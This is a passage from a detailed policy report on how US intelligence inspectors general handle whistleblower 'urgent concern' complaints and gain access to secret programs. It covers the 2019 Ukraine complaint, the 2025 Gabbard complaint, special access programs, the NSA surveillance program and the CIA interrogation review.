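The other two rejections are harder to assess. In one case, a former intelligence employee had allegedly told a subordinate to gather intelligence on Americans in violation of the rules. The IC IG found that no intelligence had been collected, that witnesses contradicted the complainant and that no records supported the story. The alleged order might also have been only a discussion. In the other, employees of an intelligence agency had allegedly abused their authority. The IC IG objected that the complainant had no firsthand knowledge of the employees' intentions and was mostly speculating.

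The IC IG gave these as reasons why the matter was not an urgent concern, but most of them are reasons to doubt a complaint's credibility. The statutory definition of an urgent concern does not mention firsthand knowledge. The office's table of outcomes lists all three complaints as both "not urgent" and not apparently credible. The IC IG may well have been right about the evidence in both cases, but treating weak evidence as a lack of urgency could close the route that Congress created for employees whose IG doesn't believe them.

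The 14-day deadline can also hurt a complaint. In the abuse-of-authority case, the office received more evidence after the deadline had passed. The IC IG may still investigate under the office's general powers, but an investigation does not restart the process of informing Congress.

The public figures don't show whether it is unusual for none of seven complaints to go forward, because the report gives no count of urgent concerns for earlier periods. It does give earlier totals for all complaints to the IC IG's hotline. The hotline received 318 complaints in these six months, the most in any half-year since October 2022. The six earlier totals ranged from 116 to 247. The urgent-concern figures also leave out complaints employees made to the other intelligence IGs, and the system for notifying the IC IG of those complaints does not yet work properly.

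The office never decided whether the complaints from the two people without standing were urgent. One was a former intelligence employee who said an intelligence officer had improperly refused to convene one of the outside panels on reprisals. The law now covers former employees, but only for matters connected with their employment. The office did not explain why this person fell outside the procedure, though it reviewed how it handles such requests and moved the work to its lawyers.

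The other complainant accused a defense contractor of writing reports from Top Secret material and selling them to foreign militaries as "open-source intelligence", meaning work based on public information. Only current and former employees of intelligence agencies and their contractors can use the urgent-concern procedure. The complainant's employer was neither, so the complainant could not use it. The IC IG referred the allegation to the Pentagon's IG and two law enforcement agencies, where the urgent-concern deadlines for informing Congress do not apply.

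## What happened when complaints were held back in 2019 and 2025?

At least twice, an intelligence employee has asked the IC IG to help get a complaint to Congress, and the complaint has stalled in the DNI's office. The 2019 complaint concerned President Trump, and Congress received it about six weeks after the employee filed it. The 2025 complaint concerned Tulsi Gabbard, then the DNI. More than eight months passed before the Gang of Eight (the party leaders of both chambers and the top two members of each intelligence committee) could read a redacted copy.

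### A complaint about the president's call

In a phone call on July 25, 2019, Trump asked Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, to do him a "favor" by announcing an investigation of Democrats including Joe Biden, a rival in the 2020 election, according to Klepper's *Attorney says Gabbard is holding up a complaint about her actions* (2026). On August 12, an intelligence employee complained about the call to the IC IG, Michael Atkinson. The employee, who had heard about the call from White House officials rather than listening to it, concluded that the president was pressing a foreign leader to help his re-election campaign.

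Atkinson decided within the 14 days allowed that the complaint was an urgent concern and appeared credible. He noted that the complainant showed "some indicia of an arguable political bias" in favor of a rival candidate but believed the allegations anyway. On August 26 he sent the complaint to Joseph Maguire, the acting DNI, who had a week to forward it to the intelligence committees. Maguire's office asked the Justice Department whether he had to send it to them.

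On September 3 the department's Office of Legal Counsel answered that he did not. Its reasoning became public three weeks later in *“Urgent Concern” Determination by the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* (2019). At the time, an urgent concern had to relate to the "funding, administration, or operation of an intelligence activity" under the DNI's authority. The office argued that a president's diplomatic call is not an intelligence activity, and that the president is not part of the intelligence community because the statute listing its members leaves out the Executive Office of the President.

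Atkinson had reasoned that the DNI leads the agencies that protect elections from foreign interference and must report on such interference after each federal election. He also thought that a senior official who sought foreign help in an election could become a counterintelligence risk. The lawyers replied that he was confusing the agencies' work with the threats they work against. They argued that the IC IG could examine whether the DNI was doing his job on election interference, but could not investigate the interference itself.

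In the most far-reaching part of their argument, the lawyers wrote that the procedure applies only to urgent concerns and so needs a "sound jurisdictional foundation" at every step. On their reading, if a complaint isn't an urgent concern, the DNI's seven-day duty never begins, even if the IG has concluded that it is one. They advised that a credible allegation of crime should go to the Justice Department instead, and the department's Criminal Division already had this one.

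The lawyers' reading of "intelligence activity" was reasonable, but under their view of the procedure, a DNI could stop any complaint by reading the definition more narrowly than the IG had. Their alternative was to send an allegation about the president to a department whose head the president can dismiss.

### The inspectors general object

Atkinson disputed the opinion in a September 17 letter. In October, roughly 70 IGs backed him in a joint letter from their umbrella body, the Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency. The Washington Times (2019) reported that they called the opinion "wrong as a matter of law and policy" and asked the department to withdraw or change it. They feared employees would stop coming forward if the executive branch could second-guess an independent IG. They also thought the opinion weakened the IC IG's independence and misread the roles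 of the two officials, according to Government Executive's *IGs Unite Against Justice Legal Opinion* (2019).

The IGs agreed with Atkinson that foreign election interference related to an intelligence activity within the DNI's jurisdiction, Law & Crime reported. They also suggested a ground he had not used. The employee had alleged that White House lawyers put the record of the call on a separate computer system reserved for highly secret intelligence. The IGs thought this might be a misuse of an intelligence system, which would bring the complaint within the definition.

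The Office of Legal Counsel (2019) stood by its opinion in its reply of October 25. Steven Engel, who led the office, wrote that the statute let the IG decide whether a complaint "appears credible" but gave neither the IG nor the DNI the final decision on whether it was urgent. Atkinson had never assessed the allegation about the computer system, and Maguire had testified that the White House's handling of its transcripts was outside his authority. Engel added that the opinion did not change employees' protections against retaliation.

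Since the 2022 changes, a DNI can no longer impose the department's conclusion on an IG who disagrees. But the definition still requires an intelligence activity, so an IG could lawfully reach the same conclusion about a similar call today.

### How Congress got the Ukraine complaint

Atkinson notified the committees directly of an unresolved dispute with the DNI, but he did not send them the complaint himself. On September 9 he wrote to the House intelligence committee that an urgent concern existed.

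Some of the committee's Democratic staff had heard from the employee before the employee went to Atkinson. But the letter gave the committee official word, which the employee could not provide, that an IG considered the complaint urgent and that the acting DNI disagreed. Congress received the complaint in late September, around the time the Justice Department published its opinion, according to Causes' *DOJ Explains Why it Withheld the Whistleblower Complaint Congress Just Received*.

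Engel himself wrote that Atkinson's notice began a negotiation with Congress that "led directly to the President's decision" to release the complaint, Atkinson's letter and the White House's record of the call. Engel had a motive to say so, because it suggested that his opinion had done Congress no lasting harm, but the dates are consistent with his account. The House impeached Trump that December, and the Senate acquitted him in February 2020. Trump dismissed Atkinson two months later.

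### Gabbard's office attacks Atkinson's evidence

On April 13, 2026, Gabbard's office released Atkinson's investigative papers and a review of his closed testimony to the House intelligence committee. In ODNI's *DNI Tulsi Gabbard Exposes Conspiracy Used by Congress to Impeach President Trump* (2026), she accused him of "putting political motivations over the truth".

Atkinson's office interviewed four people before he judged the complaint credible: the employee, a friend of the employee's, and two character references. None had firsthand knowledge of the call. The friend had helped write the intelligence agencies' assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 election, which Gabbard considers a hoax. The friend told investigators that he or she had needed to "read between the lines" and could not have reached the employee's conclusion from the transcript alone. Atkinson knew from the first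 day that the White House had a transcript but never asked for it.

Gabbard's office also questioned the employee's motives and honesty. The employee was a registered Democrat who reported having worked closely with Biden and traveled with him to Ukraine. When investigators asked who else knew about the disclosure, the employee did not mention the House committee's Democratic staff. The employee called Atkinson's office in October 2019 to admit the contact, after the press had begun to report it.

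Some of this criticism is fair. The omission reflects badly on the employee's candor. Atkinson later told the House committee that he had never considered the employee politically biased, which is in tension with the "arguable political bias" he had recorded in August. The transcript would have been better evidence than any of the interviews.

But Atkinson's right of access covered the intelligence agencies, and the White House is not one of them. He had 14 days to decide whether the complaint appeared credible, and he told the committee plainly that he had not established whether all the alleged actions took place. Gabbard's office objected that the IG's complaint form stopped requiring firsthand knowledge around that time, but the statutory definition never required it. On the central point the secondhand account also turned out to be right, since Trump had asked Zelensky for the favor.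 (The Justice Department found no campaign finance violation, but an urgent concern does not have to be a crime.)

The charge that Atkinson defied the Justice Department by writing to the House committee is weaker. Engel wrote in 2019 that Maguire, after consulting Engel's office, had supported the notice. Atkinson also did not "transmit" the complaint to Congress against the department's advice, as Gabbard's office claimed he did. He reported in his letter that the complaint existed, and the president decided to release it.

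Gabbard also referred the whistleblower for criminal prosecution. Sen. Mark Warner's office said in *Warner Statement on Gabbard’s Criminal Referral of Lawful Whistleblower* (2026) that the referral appeared to be "a retaliatory act for whistleblowing itself". Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, had by then spent months arguing with Gabbard over a complaint about her conduct.

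### A complaint about the director

The 2025 complaint grew out of an NSA-intercepted call between two foreigners. They discussed a person close to Trump, and analysts could not tell whether what they said was gossip or deliberate misinformation, according to CBS News' *DNI whistleblower complaint includes details about intercept of call between foreign nationals*. Gabbard took a paper copy of the intelligence to Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff. Andrew Bakaj, the employee's lawyer, said in The Daily Beast that the next day Gabbard told the NSA to send the details to her office instead of publishing them. Bakaj had also represented the Ukraine whistleblower.

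The employee alleged that somebody had restricted the report's distribution for political purposes, and that an intelligence agency's lawyers had failed to report a possible crime to the Justice Department, also for political purposes. Some news reports said the lawyers were Gabbard's own. The IC IG's summary to Congress referred only to the general counsel's office of "the responsible IC element", meaning one of the intelligence bodies.

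Accounts differ on when the employee complained because the employee did so in two stages. The employee first contacted the IC IG's office on April 17, 2025, Bakaj said. The first written complaint was one page long and left out compartmented intelligence (material open only to people cleared for that subject) because the employee did not know who would read it. Investigators then asked for the evidence, and the employee completed the filing on May 21, according to Whistleblower Aid. The IC IG's office dates the complaint from May 21.

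The delay is usually given as eight months, counted from either May 21 or the employee's June 6 request to contact Congress. Warner and Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, said it was more than nine months. That fits a count from the April contact, though they gave the filing date as May.

### An urgent concern that the inspector general did not find credible

Tamara Johnson, the acting IC IG, finished her review on June 4, 14 days after May 21. She concluded that the allegations would be an urgent concern "if accepted as true", but that she could not determine whether they appeared credible. Her office told the employee on June 6, and the employee asked the same day for the DNI's directions for contacting the committees securely. Johnson's acting counsel passed the request to Gabbard's acting general counsel.

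On June 9 Johnson received new evidence and now found that the first allegation did not appear credible, though she still could not assess the second, as Bertrand reported in *Whistleblower complaint centers on sharing of classified intelligence* (2026). The new evidence has not become public. Johnson's office closed the case that month without further investigation. The IC IG is supposed to report each step within three days, but nobody told the employee about the revised finding. The employee learned of it the following February.

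Johnson's change of mind affects how one judges Gabbard, though it did not affect the employee's right to go to Congress. Warner said that the law required the complaint to reach Congress within 21 days, according to Klepper's *Republicans reject complaint about Gabbard as Democrats question time it took* (2026). That timetable applies only if the IG finds a complaint credible. For this complaint, Gabbard only had to give the employee directions on how to go to Congress, and there is no deadline for doing so.

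### Eight months of waiting for directions

The IC IG's office asked Gabbard's lawyers about the directions at least once a month from June. Christopher Fox, a former Gabbard aide, became IC IG on October 16 and heard about the complaint from his office's lawyer the next day. He later attributed the delay to the complaint's complex classification, the 43-day government shutdown that began in October, and the change of IG, though the last two cannot explain the first four months of the delay.

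Fox raised the matter with Gabbard in person on December 4. She told him that her former acting general counsel had never informed her of the request, and she promised the directions "as soon as practicable". Eight weeks later, on January 30, 2026, she gave final approval to send the complaint to Congress, according to the Washington Examiner's *Complaint against Gabbard alleges DNI withheld classified info for ‘political purposes’*.

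The Wall Street Journal revealed the complaint's existence on Monday, February 2, the same day Fox wrote to the committees. The Gang of Eight got access to the complaint on Tuesday. Gabbard had therefore approved the delivery before the story appeared, though her office may have known it was coming.

Gabbard sent her directions to Fox, not to the employee. When Bakaj learned this on February 3, he wrote to her again. He warned in Whistleblower Aid's *Notice of Intent to Contact Congressional Intelligence Committees* (2026) that he would give the committees an unclassified briefing on Monday, February 9, unless he had directions by Friday. That Monday morning he received a letter from Jack Dever, Gabbard's general counsel. According to Newsday, Dever warned that Bakaj or his client might break the law by disclosing classified information, and wrote that "this is not" the way to appear before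 Congress. Bakaj then wrote to the committees asking for help getting an answer from Gabbard.

Dever argued that the employee could tell Congress only that a complaint existed. Bakaj replied that the law gives employees that right while they wait, and a separate right to submit the complaint itself. He was correct about the statute, but the employee could not submit the complaint without Gabbard's directions.

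### What the Gang of Eight could see

Fox delivered the complaint by hand. The members could read it but could not keep it or take notes. He explained that it drew on the most sensitive intelligence report his office had ever received in an urgent-concern complaint. The agency that produced the report would normally have described it to the Gang of Eight only in conversation. Only one of the office's earlier urgent-concern complaints, in 2020, had required hand delivery.

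The security problem was real, but the two sides disagreed about who had caused it. Dever blamed the employee for putting highly classified intelligence in the intake form. The employee recalls that the form contained none, and that the IG's investigators later asked for the material and specified how to submit it.

The copy was also so heavily redacted that Warner said he could not judge the complaint's credibility. The Republican chairs of the two committees, Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Rick Crawford, agreed with the IGs that it was not credible. But the two IGs, Johnson and Fox, had reached that conclusion only about the first allegation, and both said they could not assess the second.

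Fox wrote that the employee could not have known why anyone restricted the report and had only speculated. He said he would probably not find a similar complaint urgent if he received it now, but that he had to respect his predecessor's lawful determination. So if the employee had filed a few months later, Fox's office would probably have ended the procedure at its first step.

After reading the complaint, members of the Gang of Eight asked for the intelligence report itself. Gabbard's office said it could not provide an unredacted copy "due to the assertion of executive privilege". In a February 24 letter, Warner and Himes called this unprecedented and asked whether the president had asserted the privilege and, if not, who had (Sen. Mark Warner's office, *Warner, Himes Demand Answers from DNI on Delayed Whistleblower Complaint*, 2026).

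Executive privilege usually protects discussions among the president and senior advisers, and Democrats Warner and Himes could not see how it covered an intelligence report. The press had identified the person under discussion as Jared Kushner, the president's son-in-law. Warner and Himes could not confirm this, but they noted that Kushner was not a senior official in the administration.

### Gabbard's defense, and how the dispute ended

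Gabbard's office said she had acted within her legal authority throughout, Nextgov reported in *Gabbard’s office denies wrongdoing amid scrutiny over whistleblower complaint* (2026). Gabbard called the claim that she had hidden the complaint in a safe for eight months "a blatant lie". She said she had never possessed it and first saw it in late January, according to the Washington Examiner's *Gabbard denies hiding whistleblower complaint*. She said she had known of the complaint in June but believed the matter ended when Johnson found it not credible, and that she "took immediate action" when the IG's office told her in December that the complaint still had to go to Congress.

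Fox's letter supports part of Gabbard's account. His office had sent its requests to her lawyers, and he repeated without objection her statement that they had not told her. Bakaj's firm had addressed a letter to her on November 21 but sent it through the IG's office, and it isn't clear whether she saw it. The word "immediate" is harder to accept, because eight weeks passed between her meeting with Fox and her approval. Johnson's finding had not ended the matter, and Gabbard's lawyers should have told her so.

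On February 24 the employee was still waiting. Bakaj had threatened to sue if he received no directions by February 13, but no lawsuit or settlement has become public. Cotton and Crawford had already rejected the complaint, which made a committee investigation unlikely. Gabbard left office in June 2026, according to Bolt's *Tulsi Gabbard Makes a Major Move On Her Last Day As DNI* (2026). No hearing on the complaint is publicly known, and the closest thing to one was the supervised reading in February.

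### What the inspectors general achieved by contacting Congress

The two complaints were held back at different stages. In 2019 the IG endorsed the complaint, but the acting DNI refused to forward it. In 2025 the IG did not find the complaint credible, and the DNI gave the employee no directions for approaching the committees.

Atkinson told the House committee about his dispute two weeks after he sent Maguire the complaint, and Congress received the complaint about 16 days later. Johnson and Fox instead kept asking the DNI's office. If either formally notified the committees of a dispute before February 2026, the notice has not become public. They may not have regarded an unanswered request as a disagreement with the DNI.

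The committees' leaders knew about the complaint anyway. Warner said the Gang of Eight had negotiated with Gabbard for six months to see it, which would mean the talks began around August 2025. Fox's letter then gave them an account of the delay with dates, including Johnson's second finding and the monthly requests, but it did not get them an unredacted complaint or the intelligence report.

Politics probably explains much of the difference. In 2019 Democrats controlled the House committee that received Atkinson's letter, and its chairman, Adam Schiff, wanted to investigate a Republican president. In 2026 Republicans led both committees, and Warner and Himes could do little more than write letters. The seven-day limit in the Senate's pending intelligence bill would have let the employee go to the committees by mid-June 2025, but it would not have given the committees the intelligence report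 or made their chairs want to read it.

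## Can inspectors general see into the most secret programs?

By law, inspectors general (IGs) can almost always see into secret programs. The IGs of the Defense Department, the CIA and the intelligence community have a right to these programs' records, and only the head of the agency can formally stop them. But they depend on other officials to give their staff access to a program, find the files, and sometimes even tell them the program exists. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the NSA ran a large surveillance program for ten months before the White House let the agency's IG know about it.

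### Programs that a clearance does not open

To read a Top Secret file, a person needs a Top Secret clearance and a work-related reason to see the file, known as a "need to know". Some subjects also require separate admission. Intelligence agencies divide this material into compartments, while the Defense Department uses special access programs (SAPs). The department's *Special Access Program Policy* (2024) reserves SAPs for information that faces an exceptional threat or that a statute requires the department to protect this way. Managers must limit access to "the minimum number of personnel necessary". Anyone they admit must contribute to the program's "execution or oversight", so auditors can qualify.

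SAPs can also contain other SAPs. The Department of Defense's *Management, Administration, and Oversight of DoD Special Access Programs* (2024) describes "umbrellas" divided into compartments and sub-compartments, each of which counts as a separate program. An auditor with access to one program may therefore know nothing about the one beneath it.

The department acknowledges some SAPs, but the existence of an "unacknowledged" SAP is classified, according to the Federation of American Scientists, a research group that follows government secrecy. Timber Wind, a project to build a nuclear-powered rocket, was once an unacknowledged SAP. The Pentagon's IG audited it and concluded in December 1992 that officials had not adequately justified the special secrecy, but by then the project's existence had been public for more than a year.

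The secretary of defense can make an unacknowledged program even more secret by "waiving" the normal reports to Congress. Section 119 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code ordinarily requires reports to the House and Senate committees on armed services and appropriations that describe each special access program, its milestones and its costs. If the secretary decides that including some of this information in the reports would harm national security, it goes only to the chair and senior minority member of each committee. The Federation of American Scientists counts eight such recipients. The statute also lists the two appropriations subcommittees on defense, whose leaders could bring the total to 12. An Air Force (2017) policy adds the committees' staff directors and the leaders of the intelligence committees, within each committee's area of responsibility.

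Even a waived program can't lawfully begin until 30 days after the defense committees have been notified of it, because the secretary's waiver power does not cover that rule. According to a note in the U.S. Code, the legal requirement to submit the annual reports ended on December 31, 2021, although the Pentagon's 2024 rules still provide for reporting to Congress. For secret programs in much of the rest of the government, another section of the U.S. Code requires 30 days' notice to congressional leaders and a briefing before any money is spent.

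Section 119 does not mention IGs. An IG who found wrongdoing in a waived program might be able to tell only a dozen or so people in Congress, most of whom could not discuss it with their own staff. The Pentagon would probably know about the conversation, because its SAP policy applies to the IG's office and requires anyone who briefs a member of Congress on a SAP to notify the department's SAP Central Office. Contractors need that office's approval before they can give Congress any SAP material.

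### Who admits the inspector general's staff

The Department of Defense's *DoD Office of Inspector General Access to Records and Information* (2024) sets the rules for the Pentagon's IG, and Robert Storch, then the IG, approved it himself. It entitles the IG's staff to timely access to all the department's records, "regardless of classification". To see the records of a special access program (SAP), they must have the right clearances and send a program access request to the SAP Central Office, whose director reports to the deputy secretary of defense.

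Only the secretary can refuse access on national security grounds. The head of a military service or defense agency who objects to a request must tell the IG in writing within 15 working days. The IG then has another 15 working days to take the objection to the secretary. The instruction sets no deadline for the secretary to decide or for the Central Office to process the access request, so a dispute could last much longer than six weeks.

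An earlier version of the instruction provided for "expeditious and unrestricted access". The Federation of American Scientists' *DoD Inspector General Has Unrestricted Access to Classified Info* (2013) took this as a sign that the IG was well placed to oversee the Pentagon's classified programs, and even the classification system. That is a fair reading of the IG's authority, but auditors can only request access to programs they have heard of, and the IG has no seat on the committee of senior officials that governs special access programs (SAPs).

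The CIA's IG and the IC IG choose their own employees but do not decide who gets a security clearance. The U.S. Code excludes most "security-based determinations" from the IC IG's control over personnel, and the CIA's statute has a similar exclusion. The Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community reported that many of the people it hoped to hire were still waiting for security approval at the end of March 2026.

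### Three laws on access

The IC IG has the strongest right of access on paper. The office must have "direct access" to all records related to the DNI's programs, and an agency may not refuse merely because the material is highly classified or compartmented. The IC IG may also enter any intelligence agency's premises after giving reasonable notice and coordinating with that agency's own IG. The DNI must take appropriate action, which can include dismissal, against employees or contractors who fail to cooperate.

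The CIA's IG has direct access to the agency's records too, under a separate section of the U.S. Code, and employees who don't cooperate can also lose their jobs. But that section of the Code does not mention compartments. Like other IGs, the CIA's IG and the IC IG cannot subpoena a federal agency.

The Pentagon's IG is in a more awkward position. Under the U.S. Code's *Additional provisions with respect to the Inspector General*, the IG works under the secretary's "authority, direction, and control" whenever an audit, investigation or subpoena requires information about any of the following:

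- sensitive operational plans
- intelligence
- counterintelligence
- criminal investigations by other parts of the department that relate to national security
- anything else whose disclosure would seriously threaten national security

Most SAPs probably fall into at least one of these categories. The secretary has only general supervision over the IG's ordinary work, but on these subjects the IG is legally much more like any other subordinate.

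All three agency heads can stop an inquiry, on slightly different terms:

| Inspector general | Who can block an inquiry | Legal ground | What Congress must receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Department | Secretary of defense | Necessary to preserve "national security interests", where the inquiry needs information in one of the five categories | A statement from the IG within 30 days, then the secretary's reasons within another 30 |
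| CIA | CIA director | Necessary to protect "vital national security interests" | The director's reasons within seven days |
| IC IG | DNI | Necessary to protect "vital national security interests" | The DNI's reasons within seven days |

The secretary of defense can block an inquiry more easily than the CIA director or the DNI can, because the interests at stake need not be "vital", and Congress may wait up to 60 days for an explanation. But the Pentagon's IG reports to Congress first, so the secretary can't hide a refusal by failing to report it. At the CIA and the DNI's office, the official who blocks the inquiry also notifies Congress. The IG may not receive all the reasons, because that official can withhold details to protect intelligence sources and methods.

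The U.S. Code's *Special provisions concerning the Department of Justice* give the attorney general a comparable power over the Justice Department's IG in matters such as undercover operations and confidential sources. The best-known use of any of these powers came in January 1998, when Attorney General Janet Reno postponed the release of an IG report about alleged links between crack cocaine dealers and the Contras, citing law enforcement concerns. The report came out that July.

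There seems to be no public record of a defense secretary, CIA director or DNI using the power to block an inspector general's inquiry. The notices to Congress would normally be classified, so it may have happened in secret. But an official who wants to hold up an inquiry has little reason to use a power that requires a written explanation to Congress when responding slowly to a request for files has much the same effect and requires none.

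### Does "all records" mean all records?

In 2010 the FBI's lawyers began reviewing documents before the Justice Department's IG could see them, because they thought other laws might bar the FBI from handing some over. The department's Office of Legal Counsel largely agreed in an opinion dated July 20, 2015.

The Justice Department's legal opinion covered the contents of wiretaps, grand jury evidence, and consumer credit information that the FBI had obtained for national security investigations. A specific law keeps each of these confidential. The Inspector General Act of 1978 gave IGs access to "all records", but the lawyers thought this wording was too general to override those laws. They thought the IG could still see the material for many investigations, such as those into misconduct by agents, but not for every audit or review. Michael Horowitz, the department's IG, objected that Congress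 had meant "all records" literally. He also thought an IG should not need permission from the department he was examining.

The opinion's reasoning could apply to any law that keeps information secret, though the opinion did not directly concern SAPs. Congress responded with the Inspector General Empowerment Act, which became law on December 16, 2016. It set the current rule for IGs under the 1978 Act, which is that only a law expressly naming them can limit their access. Horowitz's office regained access to grand jury material.

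The new law also seems to have expanded the secretary of defense's power to restrict the Pentagon's IG. The current text lets the secretary bar the IG from "accessing information" in the five sensitive categories, as well as from carrying out an audit. The 2013 U.S. Code did not contain the words "accessing information."

Congress did not add the 2016 wording to the statutes for the CIA's IG and the IC IG. Both IGs still rely on a right to "all records", which is close to the language the Office of Legal Counsel found too weak in 2015. Of the two, only the IC IG has the sentence on compartments. A government lawyer who wanted to keep something from the CIA's IG could try the 2015 argument again.

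### Ten months without an inspector general

On October 4, 2001, President George W. Bush secretly authorized the NSA to intercept some international calls and emails of people in the United States without a court order. The program also collected bulk records of who had called or emailed whom. Bush renewed the authorization about every 45 days, and the White House tightly controlled who could know about the program.

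The NSA's IG was not cleared for the program until August 2002, according to a draft history that the IG's office wrote in March 2009 and Edward Snowden later leaked. The NSA's general counsel told the office that the president would not allow it sooner. Michael Hayden, then the agency's director, did not remember the reason, but thought it might have seemed inappropriate to bring in the IG while nobody knew how long the program would last. Joel Brenner, who became IG in April 2002, suspected that officials had been reluctant to clear an acting IG or a newcomer. By August, Hayden wanted Brenner involved, but he recalled having to "make a case" to the White House.

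For those ten months, nobody independent of the program's managers and lawyers checked whether the NSA was staying within the president's orders. In February 2003 Brenner's office learned of violations that the NSA had not reported to its usual overseers, because none of them was cleared to read the report. In March he advised Hayden to tell the president about them. When the IG's office asked to see the Justice Department's legal opinion on the program, the vice president's counsel, David Addington, refused.

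The White House and Hayden had briefed a few members of Congress on the program. Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney in July 2003 that he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse these activities". He was not allowed to consult his staff or a lawyer. An IG with investigators and access to the system could have answered many of his questions. But Brenner worked for Hayden, who had appointed him, and the NSA's IG did not yet have the protections of the 1978 Act.

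Even after The New York Times revealed the program to the public in December 2005, the president could keep investigators away from it. In 2006 Bush refused clearances to lawyers in the Justice Department's ethics office who wanted to examine the department's role, and they had to drop their inquiry until he relented the following year.

Congress ordered a full review in 2008. The IGs of the Defense Department, the Justice Department, the CIA, the NSA and the DNI's office published an unclassified report in July 2009. They found that only three Justice Department officials had known about the program until the spring of 2003. One of them, John Yoo, had written the legal opinions without the usual review by colleagues. The Justice Department's IG called this reliance on a single lawyer "extraordinary and inappropriate" and found that his analysis, at the least, misstated facts about the program.

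The IGs were also skeptical about what the program had achieved. Most of the leads it gave the FBI had no connection to terrorism, though some FBI officials still thought it valuable. Many intelligence officials struggled to name a success it had directly contributed to. Secrecy had hampered the program as well as its oversight, because the CIA had given too few of its working-level analysts access to make full use of the information.

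The IGs interviewed about 200 people, but Yoo, Addington and three other former officials declined to take part, including former Attorney General John Ashcroft and former CIA director George Tenet. The IGs could not compel them. (The Pentagon's IG can now subpoena witnesses who are not federal employees.)

The report shows that IGs could investigate one of the government's most closely held programs once they had access. But the report came almost eight years after the program began, and after the press had exposed it. The NSA's IG has since gained much stronger legal protection, but a president could still tell officials not to give the IG access to a new program. To justify this, the president could repeat the executive branch's claim from the whistleblower disputes of the 1990s that the Constitution gives the president control over classified information. The IG could protest to Congress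 only if the IG knew the program existed.

### David Grusch's hidden programs

David Grusch, a former Air Force intelligence officer who had worked on the Pentagon's study of unidentified flying objects, claimed that officials were hiding entire programs from Congress. In July 2023, he told a House subcommittee that the government had spent decades recovering and trying to copy craft of "non-human" origin. He said that other officials had told him this and that he had been denied access to the programs himself.

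Grusch had taken a complaint to the IC IG in 2022. One of his lawyers, Charles McCullough, had been the first IC IG. Grusch's law firm said the IC IG found his allegation that officials had improperly concealed information from Congress to be credible and urgent. That finding would only have meant that the complaint qualified to go to the intelligence committees. It would not have confirmed that any such craft existed.

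In March 2024 the Pentagon office that investigates such sightings reported that it had found no evidence for the claims. It traced some of the alleged programs to real secret projects that had nothing to do with extraterrestrials and concluded that others did not exist. One had been proposed to the Department of Homeland Security as a SAP, but the department's leaders rejected it. The office's explanation is much more likely than the claims. Still, outsiders have to trust the Pentagon's account of its own secret programs, and an IG who could independently see the full list could give Congress a more convincing answer.

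### Direct access in law only

The IC IG's office has a legal right to "direct access" but no technical means of reaching most records outside the DNI's own office. It must often ask people close to the subject of an inquiry to find them. The office said in its 2026 semiannual report that this creates "opportunities for concealment or obstruction". A request can also warn the subject what investigators are looking for, and investigators can't easily tell whether the results of someone else's search are complete.

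Other agencies and their IGs both contributed to the delays that the office reported for the six months to March 2026. The office said the other IGs generally cooperated but had their own priorities and limited resources. It put the details in the classified version of the report, so the public can't tell which agencies were slow or what the records concerned.

The access section of the unclassified version describes the delays but does not clearly state whether the office had full and direct access, which the IC IG must certify in each report. The office expects intentional or unintentional delays to continue, including in urgent-concern cases, unless someone funds secure systems that let its staff retrieve records directly. The IC IG has 14 days to decide in those cases, so an agency that takes three weeks to find a file can leave the IC IG to decide without it.

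## What have inspectors general told Congress about secret wrongdoing?

IGs have uncovered serious wrongdoing in secret programs and told members of Congress about it, but those members often could not or did not act. The best-documented case is the CIA IG's 2004 review of the agency's program for detaining and interrogating terrorism suspects. The leaders of both intelligence committees learned of the review's findings within about two months, but the rest of the Senate committee did not officially learn that the program existed until 2006.

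### How the interrogation review began

In March 2002 the CIA captured Abu Zubaydah, whom it believed to be a senior al-Qaeda leader. That August the Justice Department advised that ten "enhanced" techniques would not violate the law against torture. They included slaps, confinement in a box, up to 11 days without sleep, and waterboarding, which makes a person feel that he is drowning.

According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Committee Study of the Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014), John Helgerson, the CIA's IG, first heard of the program in November 2002, when the head of the CIA's operations directorate told him about it and about the death of a detainee. By then the CIA had held at least 22 detainees, including the one who died. In January 2003 the same official asked Helgerson to investigate what officers had done to another detainee, Abd al-Rahim al-Nashiri. Some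 employees separately told the IG's office that they feared human rights violations, and Helgerson opened a general review.

Helgerson's team interviewed more than 100 people, collected over 30,000 pages of documents, visited interrogation sites and reviewed 92 videotapes. A CIA lawyer had watched the tapes in late 2002 and reported that the interrogators had followed the Justice Department's guidance. Helgerson's staff watched them in May 2003 and disagreed, counting 83 applications of water to Abu Zubaydah. The CIA had told the department that interrogators would apply a little water in a controlled way, but the tapes showed interrogators continuously pouring large volumes. The staff also found that the tapes did not cover a 21-hour period that included two waterboarding sessions. The CIA destroyed the tapes in 2005, so no one can repeat the review.

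### What Helgerson found

The CIA Office of Inspector General's *Counterterrorism Detention and Interrogation Activities* (May 7, 2004) describes many acts that the Justice Department had never approved. One officer with no training as an interrogator used an unloaded handgun and a power drill to frighten al-Nashiri. Others staged mock executions. A contractor in Afghanistan allegedly beat a prisoner with a metal flashlight, and the prisoner died. Interrogators waterboarded Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who planned the September 11 attacks, 183 times. The CIA's director issued no formal rules on interrogation until January 2003, after many of the unauthorized acts.

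Helgerson also examined the program's legal basis. The Justice Department had addressed only whether the techniques were torture, not whether they broke a separate treaty commitment to prevent "cruel, inhuman or degrading" treatment. Helgerson recommended that the CIA get an up-to-date legal opinion, but he did not declare the program illegal. He concluded that detaining terrorists had produced valuable intelligence, but that it was hard to measure how much the harsh techniques had contributed.

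The Justice Department wanted changes to the review. Goldsmith (2004), who headed the department's Office of Legal Counsel, wrote to the CIA's director that the review's account of the attorney general's remarks at a July 2003 meeting was ambiguous. The CIA's general counsel said the attorney general had approved of repeated waterboarding at that time. Helgerson (2004) declined to change the text but sent the department's objections to the president's Intelligence Oversight Board so that the board could read them alongside the review.

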